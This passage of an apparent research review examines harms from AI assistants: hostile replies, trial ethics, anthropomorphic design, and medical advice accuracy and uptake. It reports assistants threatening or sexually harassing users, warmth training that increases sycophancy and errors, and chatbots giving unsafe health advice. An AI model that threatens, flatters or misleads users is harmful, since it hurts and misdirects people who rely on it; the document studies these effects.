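Some older experiments come closer. *The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (2014) describes one in which people who talked to a bot with a negative manner used more angry words and fewer positive ones than people whose bot had a positive manner. They were rather passive towards the negative bot and didn't try to retaliate. *Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research* (2014) warns that reactions in some of these studies may reflect the novelty of a rude machine, and that some conversations were very short. In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (2019), a robot made either encouraging or discouraging remarks while people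 played 35 rounds of a game against it.

Knowing that they are dealing with a machine doesn't seem to protect people much from being upset by it. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Zadro and colleagues in which people played catch on a screen with two computer-controlled characters. When the characters stopped throwing them the ball, people felt angry and reported lower self-esteem and a weaker sense of belonging, even when they knew that the characters were following a script. This supports the suspicion that a threat from Bing could upset a reader who knew that no person had written it. But feeling left out of a game for a few minutes is very different from lasting harm.

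Hostility is also hard to stage convincingly. In *Trolls Without Borders*, an experiment on abuse during online games, at least half of the students in every country guessed what the study was about, and the effects were small.

Evidence about newer chatbots is mostly incidental or comes from complaints. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared styles of chatbot feedback, and some people found the more challenging style "rude" or "snarky"; one was startled by its aggression. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined Replika users' reports of unwanted sexual advances by the chatbot. Some users described disgust and psychological distress. These reports show that such outputs can upset people, but not how common distress is, because people who weren't upset had little reason to complain.

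Studies of public conversations also have the problem of voluntary use. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) analysed chats that users had posted online, in which the users started most of the harmful exchanges. Someone who provokes a chatbot into violent language may enjoy it, or may already be distressed. In either case, comparing them with other users would not reveal the effect of the chatbot's reply.

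No published trial appears to have assigned people to hostile replies from a modern assistant and followed them for weeks. Researchers have moved to studying companionship, flattery and dependence. This is partly sensible, because flattery is now a common fault in assistants, while OpenAI's judge rarely found harassment in GPT-5.4's replies. But the 2024 question remains unanswered, and research ethics makes it difficult to answer.

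### The ethics of assigning people to toxic outputs

The case against such a trial can be set out as an argument:

1. Researchers should not expose people to something they expect to cause serious harm, unless those people stand to gain enough from it themselves.
2. People gain nothing from an assistant that insults them or encourages their delusions.
3. A trial can show whether toxic outputs cause serious harm only if it includes outputs that are toxic enough to cause it.

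It follows that researchers should not run any trial that could answer the question.

The first premise depends heavily on the word "expect". Nobody knows whether one hostile reply does a healthy adult lasting harm, which is the reason to run a trial. But we would expect harm from giving a suicidal person an assistant that approves of suicide, so the premise applies fully and no safeguard would make that trial acceptable.

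The second premise is hard to dispute, since being paid to take part is not a benefit of being insulted. The third is the weakest. A trial of mildly unpleasant replies could show whether the effect fades within an hour or grows over several weeks, which would be worth knowing even if nobody came to serious harm. Ibrahim and colleagues did something similar when they assigned participants to receive flattery that the researchers suspected was bad for them. But finding a small effect from sarcasm would not be enough to predict the effect of a death threat.

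Researchers sometimes show people much worse material. For *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), a study of disguised toxic text, 370 people read hate speech, violent threats, sexual harassment and references to self-harm for 10 to 25 minutes. The researchers say the harm was real. They defend the study on the grounds that participants had full warning and could leave at any time, the toxic passages were short, and nothing was aimed at anyone personally.

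Those are good protections, but they would remove much of what a trial of assistants needs to study. Bing's threat to von Hagen, for example, was about him personally. A person who confides in an assistant and gets a cruel reply may be hurt because the reply was personal and unexpected. Warning participants that the assistant may be cruel would make their consent better informed but remove the surprise. The best compromise is probably a general warning that some replies may be upsetting, without saying when or how.

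Consent also raises the question of whom to admit. Excluding people with a history of mental illness protects them, but then the trial can't show what happens to the people who may be most at risk. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* did not screen participants for past trauma, partly for this reason and partly because the questions would be intrusive. Its participants read for 25 minutes, and skipping the screening would be harder to justify in a trial that exposed people to personal abuse for a month.

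A stopping rule ends a trial, or one person's part in it, when a measure crosses a limit set in advance. The measure has to be an early sign of harm, such as a steep fall in mood over three days, because stopping after a suicide attempt would be far too late. Such a rule works best for harm that builds up slowly and that people are willing to report, and it doesn't prevent the immediate effect of a single vicious reply.

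Debriefing means telling people afterwards what was done to them and why. It can correct a false belief, and it may help someone to hear that the insults came from a script, but it can't make them forget what they read. It also makes long-term effects harder to measure. If researchers debrief people straight away and it works, there may be no long-term effect left to measure. If they wait a month to see whether the effect lasts, they may leave people upset in the meantime.

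Another design avoids most of these problems by removing toxic outputs instead of adding them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did this with toxic posts in people's social media feeds. A company could add an extra filter for half of a group of consenting users, leave the ordinary product unchanged for the rest, and ask both groups how they are doing. Nobody would see anything worse than the ordinary product would have shown them. The company would need to be unsure whether the filter was an improvement, which is plausible because filters sometimes block replies that a person in crisis needs.

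The drawback is that the trial has to be very large. Suppose that 6 in every 100,000 replies abuse the user, and that each person gets 1,000 replies during the trial. Only about 6% of people without the filter will see any abuse. If seeing it worsens their mood by 0.2 standard deviations, the two groups' average moods will differ by 0.06 × 0.2, or 0.012 standard deviations. By the formula above, detecting that reliably would take about 109,000 people in each group. A university could hardly recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could.

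## Whether human-like features increase the harm

A threat might hurt more when spoken in a human voice, and bad advice might be more tempting from an assistant that feels like a friend. The fourth item of the 2024 proposal calls for research on both possibilities, which involve anthropomorphism. Manzini and colleagues define this as attributing human-like characteristics to things that aren't human.

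A human-like feature is part of the product, such as a voice, a claim to have feelings, or a memory of past conversations. Anthropomorphism is the user's belief, or half-belief, that the assistant is like a person. A human-like feature doesn't always produce that belief. A survey summarised in *AI models as consciousness attributors* found that the same cue made some people more inclined to think a model was conscious and others less. People can also form the belief with very little prompting. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, some participants attributed mental states to word games. The distinction affects how to read the evidence, because researchers can randomly assign people to a feature but can only measure the belief.

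### Two claims and how to test them

Besides their suspicion about sound and images, Manzini and colleagues suggest that a sudden failure could be worse for someone who has a relationship with the assistant. To test whether human-like features make disturbing content hurt more, researchers would need four groups, who get either disturbing or harmless replies from either a human-like or a plain assistant. With distress measured in each group,

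extra harm = (human-like, disturbing − human-like, harmless) − (plain, disturbing − plain, harmless)

The subtraction is necessary because a human-like assistant may change people's mood even when its replies are harmless.

The other claim is that users who feel they are talking to a trusted friend will follow the assistant's advice even when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving identical advice, some of it wrong, through a human-like assistant and a plain one, and counting how many people follow the wrong advice. The plain assistant is needed for comparison because people also follow wrong directions from satellite navigation, which they don't regard as a friend. Researchers should also count how often people follow the good advice, since an assistant that people trust more may help them more when it is right.

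### A companion chatbot against word games

In a 21-day trial, Guingrich and Graziano compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games such as Wordle. Of the 183 participants, 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a questionnaire score for satisfaction with relationships and daily life. But with about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.45 standard deviations, which is more than twice the size of the effects in the flattery trial.

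The groups did differ in their desire to connect socially, scored from 1 to 5. Chatbot users averaged 1.95 on day 7 and 1.94 on day 14, compared with 1.46 and 1.49 for the word-game players. By day 21 the difference was not significant. The paper describes this as a desire to connect with other people, but the questions asked only whether participants wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so someone looking forward to their next chat with Replika could have agreed with all three.

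The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. They proposed that people who want more connection see the chatbot as more human, and that it therefore has more impact on their social lives. The link from desire to anthropomorphism had a coefficient of 0.54, and the link from anthropomorphism to impact had one of 0.30. Multiplying them gives the indirect effect:

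0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

This is a little over half of the total link of 0.29 between desire and impact.

The product measures cause and effect only if the links run in the proposed direction and nothing else influences both anthropomorphism and impact. The study randomly assigned who got the chatbot, but not who wanted connection or who saw Replika as human. Someone enthusiastic about AI might rate Replika as both lifelike and good for their social life. Or someone might come to see it as more human because they found it helpful. The analysis could produce the same numbers in either case. It can show that the data are compatible with the proposed route, and a missing link would have been evidence against it, but proving it would take an experiment that changed how human-like the chatbot was.

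The link between anthropomorphism and impact may also partly reflect how people fill in rating scales, because the coefficient was practically the same among the word-game players (0.31) as for Replika. "Impact" was the participants' own rating and counted helpful and harmful effects alike, and those who saw Replika as more human generally rated its effects as more positive, so the result isn't evidence of harm.

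### Turning the features up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied human-like features directly. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a version of the Llama 3.1 model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, including by joking, simulating emotions, claiming lived experience and showing personal interest.

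The researchers controlled how relationship-seeking the model was with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it processed the conversation. They multiplied the list by one of five doses. A dose of +1 made the model strongly relationship-seeking, −1 made it cold and formal, and 0 left it unchanged. Participants could not easily talk the model out of its manner, whereas users often can when a developer has only instructed a model to be friendly.

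The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Sees the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Finds that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feels understood by and connected to the AI | +10.3 |
| Feels sad when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
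| Believes that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Relies on the AI | +2.7 |
| Feels comfortable disclosing personal matters | +2.5 |

Attachment, enjoyment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a dose of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people found excessive emotion from a machine off-putting. Judging by Kirk and colleagues' tests of 100 models, the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28. Making such a model somewhat friendlier would therefore probably increase attachment, but making it much friendlier might not.

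People's enjoyment of relationship-seeking models also faded. The models' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew over the same period, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimated one extra such person for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. They call this pattern a signal of dependency, though it is a trend in ratings rather than a diagnosis.

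Attachment isn't in itself a harm, and the trial found no effect on health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and 0.04 in social health. This is much stronger evidence of no effect than the word-game trial provides, at least over four weeks. Giving the model a memory of past conversations made no difference to health and little to attachment. When the models had no memory, people still felt that the friendlier ones remembered more.

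The steering changed what the model said as well as how it said it. In separate tests over a slightly wider range of doses, the model's score for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 37% to 89%. Some participants may therefore have become attached to the assistant because it agreed with them, rather than because it seemed human.

### Does disturbing content hurt more?

No published trial appears to have given people the same disturbing replies from a human-like assistant and a plain one, so the claim that human-like features increase the harm is untested. The nearest evidence on voice comes from ordinary conversations in a four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. People who typed had more emotional exchanges with the chatbot and disclosed more about themselves than people who spoke to it. Fang and colleagues suggest that someone reading text can imagine whatever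 voice suits them. Among people who spoke to the chatbot, those given an engaging voice tended to make small talk, while those given a neutral voice mainly sought advice and information.

A voice therefore doesn't automatically make a conversation more intimate. But this says little about a spoken threat, whose tone the listener can't choose.

Human-like features could even weaken the effect of hostile content. One participant in *Polite But Boring?* couldn't take the snarky chatbot seriously and compared it to "a comedic routine". Another was annoyed that it tried so hard to convey human emotion instead of giving useful information. These are individual comments, but they are a good reason to leave open whether human-like features strengthen or weaken the effect, as Manzini and colleagues do.

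### Do people follow more bad advice?

Kirk and colleagues' trial came closer to testing this claim. Its reliance score includes a question about whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. The score rose by only 2.7 points. It also counts wishing to talk to the AI between sessions, and it doesn't distinguish acting on good advice from acting on bad advice.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, measured trust by how people acted when money was at stake. They assigned 2,400 people in six countries to versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. The most human-like version had a name, a human emoji, an informal style, varying response times and a warm manner. Participants rated it 0.39 points more human-like than the plainest version on a five-point scale, and they sent it more messages.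 Participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The two versions received almost exactly the same amount (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations), and the results ruled out an overall effect as large as 0.2.

The human-like version didn't seem more competent or intelligent, which may be why people didn't trust it more. But the conversations lasted about four minutes and covered everyday subjects such as food. Entrusting points to a chatbot is also not the same as taking its advice. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for medical or financial advice, or for someone in a crisis.

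*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) measured advice-taking. 410 Americans judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's, and could then change their own. This advice actually came from earlier participants and was right only 62% of the time. When it contradicted people's answers, they switched 58% of the time. Their own answers were about as accurate as the advice, so roughly half of the contradicting advice must have been wrong, and following it did not noticeably improve their scores.

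People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they did not take more of its advice (the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.10). People who thought it was more intelligent took considerably more of it. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 conversations in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, and similarly found that competence predicted how much people trusted the models, but not how much they anthropomorphized them. Warmth predicted both, however, and the effects were stronger for personal subjects such as relationship advice.

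Little evidence supports the simple claim that people obey an assistant because it seems to have feelings. Seeming competent may be more dangerous. But Colombatto and colleagues measured people's beliefs about the assistant and did not assign its features, and a quiz about populations is very different from a frightened person asking a trusted companion whether to stop taking a medicine. Nobody seems to have tested that situation by varying the assistant's features while keeping its advice identical.

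### Warmth and accuracy

Human-like features could also cause harm by making the advice worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,700 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared them with the original models on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

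The warm models made more mistakes. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average was 7.4, and the largest average increase for any of the four question sets was 8.6, on medicine. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In a summary with the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) says a warm model might equivocate when asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, while most models say plainly that this is a hoax.

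The training process doesn't seem to be the cause. Three of the models were also trained on the same replies rewritten in a cold style, and they did about as well as the original models or better. Merely instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect. General tests of knowledge and mathematics showed almost no decline except in the smallest model, so a developer relying on these tests could miss the problem.

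This effect comes at an earlier step than the one Manzini and colleagues worried about, and the two would multiply. If warmth raised the error rate in the berry example from 2% to 3%, cases of illness would rise from 19 to 28 or 29. If it also persuaded three in ten readers to eat the berries, instead of one in five, there would be about 43 cases.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not users, so they can't say whether anyone would have acted on the extra mistakes. All five models are now old, and companies may train for warmth more carefully. The researchers suggest using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. If that works, developers could make assistants that are both kind and accurate.

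### The case for human-like features

Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledge in *All Too Human?* that the effects of human-like AI are "often benign" before setting out the risks. In an earlier survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% of participants wanted AI to be more human-like than the chatbot they had just used. The review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* cites evidence that an empathetic chatbot may improve people's mood after others have excluded them, and that a human-like design made patients more satisfied with a counselling chatbot. Coldness has drawbacks too. Of the people who chose to say goodbye to Kirk and colleagues' coldest model, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

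These benefits don't refute either claim, because a friendly manner could help in most conversations and still make the rare bad one worse. The balance depends on how rare the bad ones are. If one reply in 10,000 is abusive, and friendliness makes every other reply slightly more pleasant, the hurt it adds to the abusive reply would have to be about 10,000 times the pleasure it adds to an ordinary one to cancel the benefit. The added hurt could be that large if the reply contributes to a suicide, but not if it causes a few hours of distress. Wrong advice is much more common than abuse, so the argument for friendliness is weaker where people ask about medicines or money.

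The measured benefits are also modest. Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 compared with the relationship-avoiding ones, and this gain shrank over the month. Greater willingness to disclose personal matters can help patients tell a chatbot about their symptoms, but it also gives the company more private information about its users.

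## How accurate assistants' advice is and whether people follow it

Bad advice causes harm only if someone acts on it, so researchers need to measure both how often an assistant's advice is bad and how often people follow it. Most of the evidence is about health. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

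### Three kinds of bad advice

Advice can be bad because it contains a false statement, draws a faulty inference, or lacks a warning. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of each.

When asked whether a mother with herpes can breastfeed, Google's Gemini wrongly answered that she could express milk from the affected breast and feed it to the baby. This advice is dangerous because the milk could infect the baby, and herpes often kills infants.

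Another question was how to treat "pregnancy sciatica". GPT-4o explained what sciatica is and how to relieve it. That information may have been correct, but the answer assumed that the user had sciatica. The user's question didn't establish this, since back pain in pregnancy can also be a sign of premature labour.

In the third example, a parent asked what to do about a suicidal child. Meta's Llama sensibly suggested asking the child directly about thoughts of suicide, but did not tell the parent to go to an emergency department if the child said yes.

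Tests of isolated facts mainly catch false statements. A tester can ask whether milk from an infected breast is safe and mark the answer right or wrong, but this doesn't show whether an assistant would leave out a needed warning. Medical exams do test inference, but the examiner has already supplied the facts. One licensing question that Draelos and colleagues reproduce includes the patient's age, pulse, blood pressure, weight loss and eye examination, and a list of possible answers. Patients ask things like "Why is my stomach swollen and hard?", and an assistant may need to ask for more details before it can answer well.

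Patients' questions can also make a model more likely to give a bad answer. Duke Today's *The Hidden Risks of Asking AI for Health Advice* (2026) describes a collection of 11,000 health conversations in which people asked emotional, leading or risky questions, unlike those in exams. The researchers were particularly interested in answers that were technically correct but unsafe because they missed the medical context.

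### How doctors graded 888 answers

Draelos and colleagues wanted questions that ordinary people ask. They took 91 from a set of common searches that Google had released, and used a search engine to generate another 131. The 222 questions covered internal medicine, children's health and women's health. Between September and December 2024, the researchers typed each one into the public websites of four chatbots: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. (Fifteen of the Llama answers came from the slightly older Llama 3.0.)

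Fifteen doctors shared the grading. For each question, one doctor graded all four answers without knowing which chatbot had written which. An answer was acceptable if it was as good as one a specialist would write. Otherwise the doctor marked it as problematic and recorded what was wrong. The label "unsafe" meant that some part of the answer could harm a patient who acted on it. Separate labels covered false or outdated content, missing information, missing questions about the patient's history, and poor writing.

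Separate labels for error and danger are useful because answers often have one without the other. An answer that gets the history of a vaccine wrong probably won't hurt anyone, while Llama's reply to the parent could be disastrous even if every sentence in it was true.

The doctors found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. They considered 5.0% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's. The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient's history. All four chatbots did badly when asked what to do about bleeding in pregnancy, where the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is.

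These rates are approximate. Claude's 5% is based on 11 faulty answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. Only one doctor graded each answer, and another might have been stricter. The faults vary a lot in seriousness, from a diet that cuts 750 calories a day to giving water to young babies, which can kill them.

The definition of a bad answer matters at least as much as the sample. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports a February 2025 audit of five chatbots on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The half rated poor includes answers that were merely incomplete, so it isn't comparable with the 5% to 13.5% of answers that could hurt someone.

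### HealthBench

The chatbots in both studies are now old. OpenAI has tested newer models with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that it released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 doctors who had worked in 60 countries helped develop HealthBench. The model being tested answers the user's last message, and a judge model checks the answer against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), the score is the total points for the criteria met divided by the maximum possible. This resembles the scoring of *DistressBench*, except that in HealthBench an answer loses points for meeting a criterion that describes something harmful.

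Suppose that a parent asks how to bring down a baby's fever, and doctors have written four criteria. Two assistants answer.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs emergency care | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks how old the baby is | +6 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | +4 | Yes | No |
| Suggests giving a young baby water | −8 | Yes | No |

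The maximum is 20 points, for an answer that meets the three positive criteria and avoids the harmful one. Answer A scores (10 + 6 + 4 − 8) / 20, or 60%, and Answer B scores 10 / 20, or 50%. Answer A could kill a baby, but it scores higher because it is more thorough in other respects.

Draelos and colleagues also object that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a doctor thought of it in advance. If nobody had written the criterion about water, Answer A would have scored 100%. No list of criteria can include every way to give bad advice, but a human grader who reads the whole answer can at least notice unexpected problems.

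In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 on HealthBench, compared with 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company believes leading models are close to the test's noise ceiling, beyond which score differences no longer reliably reflect differences in quality. It therefore recommends HealthBench Professional, which consists of requests from clinicians. On that test, GPT-5.5 scored 51.8, Sol 60.5 and Astra 64.7.

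These scores include a penalty to offset the advantage of longer answers. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost

(3,185 − 2,000) / 500 × 1.47 ≈ 3.5 points

from a raw score of 68.2.

Astra's score of 64.7 comes from a test weighted towards difficult conversations, so it does not mean that 35% of Astra's advice is wrong. Doctors deliberately looked for the models' weaknesses in about a third of the examples, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, and the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. Answers written by doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored only 43.7.

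OpenAI also monitors health answers in real use. In June 2026, it announced that the share with at least one possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. That is encouraging, but OpenAI didn't publish the share itself, so it could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.029%. Monitoring for factual problems may also overlook answers that are accurate but leave out a necessary warning.

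### Advice given before the facts are known

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) examines how newer models respond to a vague first message. The team wrote four cases in which a serious illness at first sounded minor, and sent them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026.

In one case, the patient reported throwing up and suggested food poisoning. In later messages, the patient said they had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition. All three models began with home care for an upset stomach, and none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. A patient who stopped reading after the home care advice might not have sought urgent care.

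Across the four cases, 9 of the 12 first replies included self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None did after the researchers added a short general instruction to ask questions first. Even with that instruction, only one of the three models produced any questions for the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines.

Hua and colleagues chose these cases to demonstrate the problem, so 9 out of 12 is not an estimate of how often it happens. The models did better when the first message sounded alarming. All three responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions. They also usually corrected a dangerous plan, such as sleeping it off, once the patient mentioned it.

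### A model that knows the answer and a user who doesn't get it

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a trial led by Andrew Bean that shows people can make poor decisions even when the model they use has the relevant knowledge. Nearly 1,300 members of the public each received detailed medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to identify what might be wrong and choose what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some participants used a language model, while the control group used other sources, such as a web search or their own judgement.

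GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios on their own, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026). People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

At least 60 percentage points were therefore lost during the conversations. Some of the loss came before the model gave its advice, because participants didn't know which details to give it. Nature Asia (2026) reports that in 30 conversations the researchers read, people often gave incomplete or incorrect information. The models also gave very different answers after small changes in wording. Some was also lost after the model replied, because many replies mixed good and bad suggestions and participants couldn't tell which were which. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how much each problem contributed.

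A model with more medical knowledge would have made little difference to these participants, since even a perfect score would have been only about five points above 94.9%. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) concludes that chatbots need to get much better at asking for information that patients may not realise is relevant.

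The participants were not ill themselves, and it is hard to say which way this biased the result. Someone with a real headache can check whether their neck is stiff, while a participant knew only what was in the scenario. But the scenario also gave participants the important facts, which a real patient might never think to mention.

### Do people act on personal advice?

People may choose an answer in a study without changing what they do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people two to three weeks after they talked to an assistant whether they had followed its advice. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people in Britain for a randomised trial. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The control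 group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the assistant's advice. In the control group, which received advice about hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed it. Reported uptake was slightly higher when the assistant had been given personal information about the user (77.7%) than when it had not (73.6%).

People did not seem to be more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice that a judge model had rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse the action was. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice. But the participants came from the general population and mostly raised fairly minor problems, so few were making desperate decisions.

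The advice had no detectable lasting effect on well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people had crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety or become noticeably worse. Because the control group also talked to an assistant, these results can't show how people would have fared without one.

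The advice may have influenced fewer people than these figures suggest. Some people might have said they followed it because they thought the researchers wanted to hear that. Others might have already been planning to do what the assistant suggested, such as going to bed earlier because they were tired.

### Multiplying accuracy by uptake

As in the berry example, multiplying the share of answers that are unsafe by the share of users who act on them gives the share of users who act on unsafe advice. If 5% of answers are unsafe and 60% of users act on them, 3% of users act on unsafe advice. A less accurate assistant could have a lower figure. If 10% of its answers were unsafe but only 20% of users acted on them, the result would be 2%. Comparing the two assistants therefore requires measuring both their accuracy and how often users act on their answers.

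The 3% assumes that people follow unsafe advice as often as they follow advice in general. Overall uptake is a poor guide to this, because safe answers dominate the average. With an overall uptake of 60%,

0.60 = 0.05 × (uptake of unsafe advice) + 0.95 × (uptake of safe advice)

If 5% of users receive unsafe advice and 60% of all users follow the advice they receive, a survey that measures only overall uptake cannot show how many users acted on unsafe advice. The share could be zero, if 63% of users given safe advice followed it, or 5%, if 58% did.

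Luettgau and colleagues' trial doesn't settle the question, because a filter caught harmful replies before participants saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Filtering was the ethical way to run the trial, but the 75.6% rate therefore applies only to advice that had passed a safety check.

An answer can also contain several suggestions, and people may follow only some of them. For crusty eyelashes, Llama recommended putting diluted tea tree oil on the eyelids, which can injure the eyes. A user who tried only a different suggestion from the same answer would count as following the advice but would not face that danger. To multiply the two rates properly, researchers would need to measure how often people follow the unsafe suggestion itself.

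### Do people follow bad advice less often?

People who can recognise bad advice might ignore it, in which case 3% would be too high. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to do this. The researchers wrote 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. In a preliminary test, students got 47% right, about the same as guessing.

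In the main experiments, people answered all 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor. In most conditions, the advisor was a language model that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. The researchers used the last conversation to measure how much people still relied on it.

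Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation went on to follow a model's advice 67% of the time if it had been right in every conversation, and 21% of the time if it had been wrong in every conversation. Participants who never learned the correct answers followed the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

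Jones and colleagues also found that people tended to rely on the model heavily from the start, rather than gradually coming to trust it, and relied on it less only after seeing it make mistakes.

Being right gave the model an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer, but people usually ask for advice because they are unsure. This finding agrees with the earlier quiz about populations, in which people often switched to the answer labelled as ChatGPT's without becoming noticeably more accurate.

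If these rates carried over to health advice, and 5% of answers were unsafe, about 1% of users would act on unsafe advice when they had quick feedback (5% × 21%), and 2.4% when they had none (5% × 48%). These figures are only illustrative, because the experiments used puzzles with nothing important at stake. People asking about their health rarely get feedback as clear as an answer key. Most stomach upsets go away whatever people do, so bad advice will often seem to have worked. If an assistant wrongly tells someone not to worry about a lump, they may not discover the mistake for a year.

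People seem to notice some kinds of bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI system justified it badly. A careful reader may catch a faulty inference from the text alone, but spotting a false statement usually takes outside knowledge. A missing warning is probably the hardest to notice, because the users who need it don't already know about the risk.

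Style may also make bad advice more persuasive. Of the strategies that Jones and colleagues examined, flattering the participant was most strongly associated with success. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from assistants that flattered them more. Neither result shows that flattery caused people to follow the advice, but they are a reason to worry about assistants that are warm and inaccurate.

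### What people would have done otherwise

Critics of such tests can object that assistants don't have to be perfect. People also get bad advice from websites, relatives and doctors, and many would otherwise get no advice at all. On this view, a fair test would compare people's outcomes with an assistant to the outcomes the same people would have had without one.

Draelos and colleagues calculate that if 5% of answers were unsafe, assistants could be giving more than two million unsafe answers a month to Americans' questions. That number is alarming, but by itself it doesn't show that anyone is worse off than before, which is the right comparison for deciding whether assistants do more harm than good.

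The Oxford trial is the best test of the objection so far, and its result supports neither side. People who used language models did not do measurably better than people who used a web search or their own judgement. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

AI does better in studies that compare the quality of the advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on the discussion site Reddit. OpenAI had one group of doctors write answers to health questions and another compare them with answers from its models. The second group rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the first group's and found fewer missed warning signs in them.

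OpenAI was testing its own product, though, and the doctors in its comparison had only a conversation to work from, which removed some of their main advantages. Draelos and colleagues point out that a patient's own doctor has usually met them before, can read their medical records, and may be able to see how ill they look. The comparison is therefore more relevant to someone who would otherwise write to an unfamiliar doctor online than to someone who would go to a clinic.

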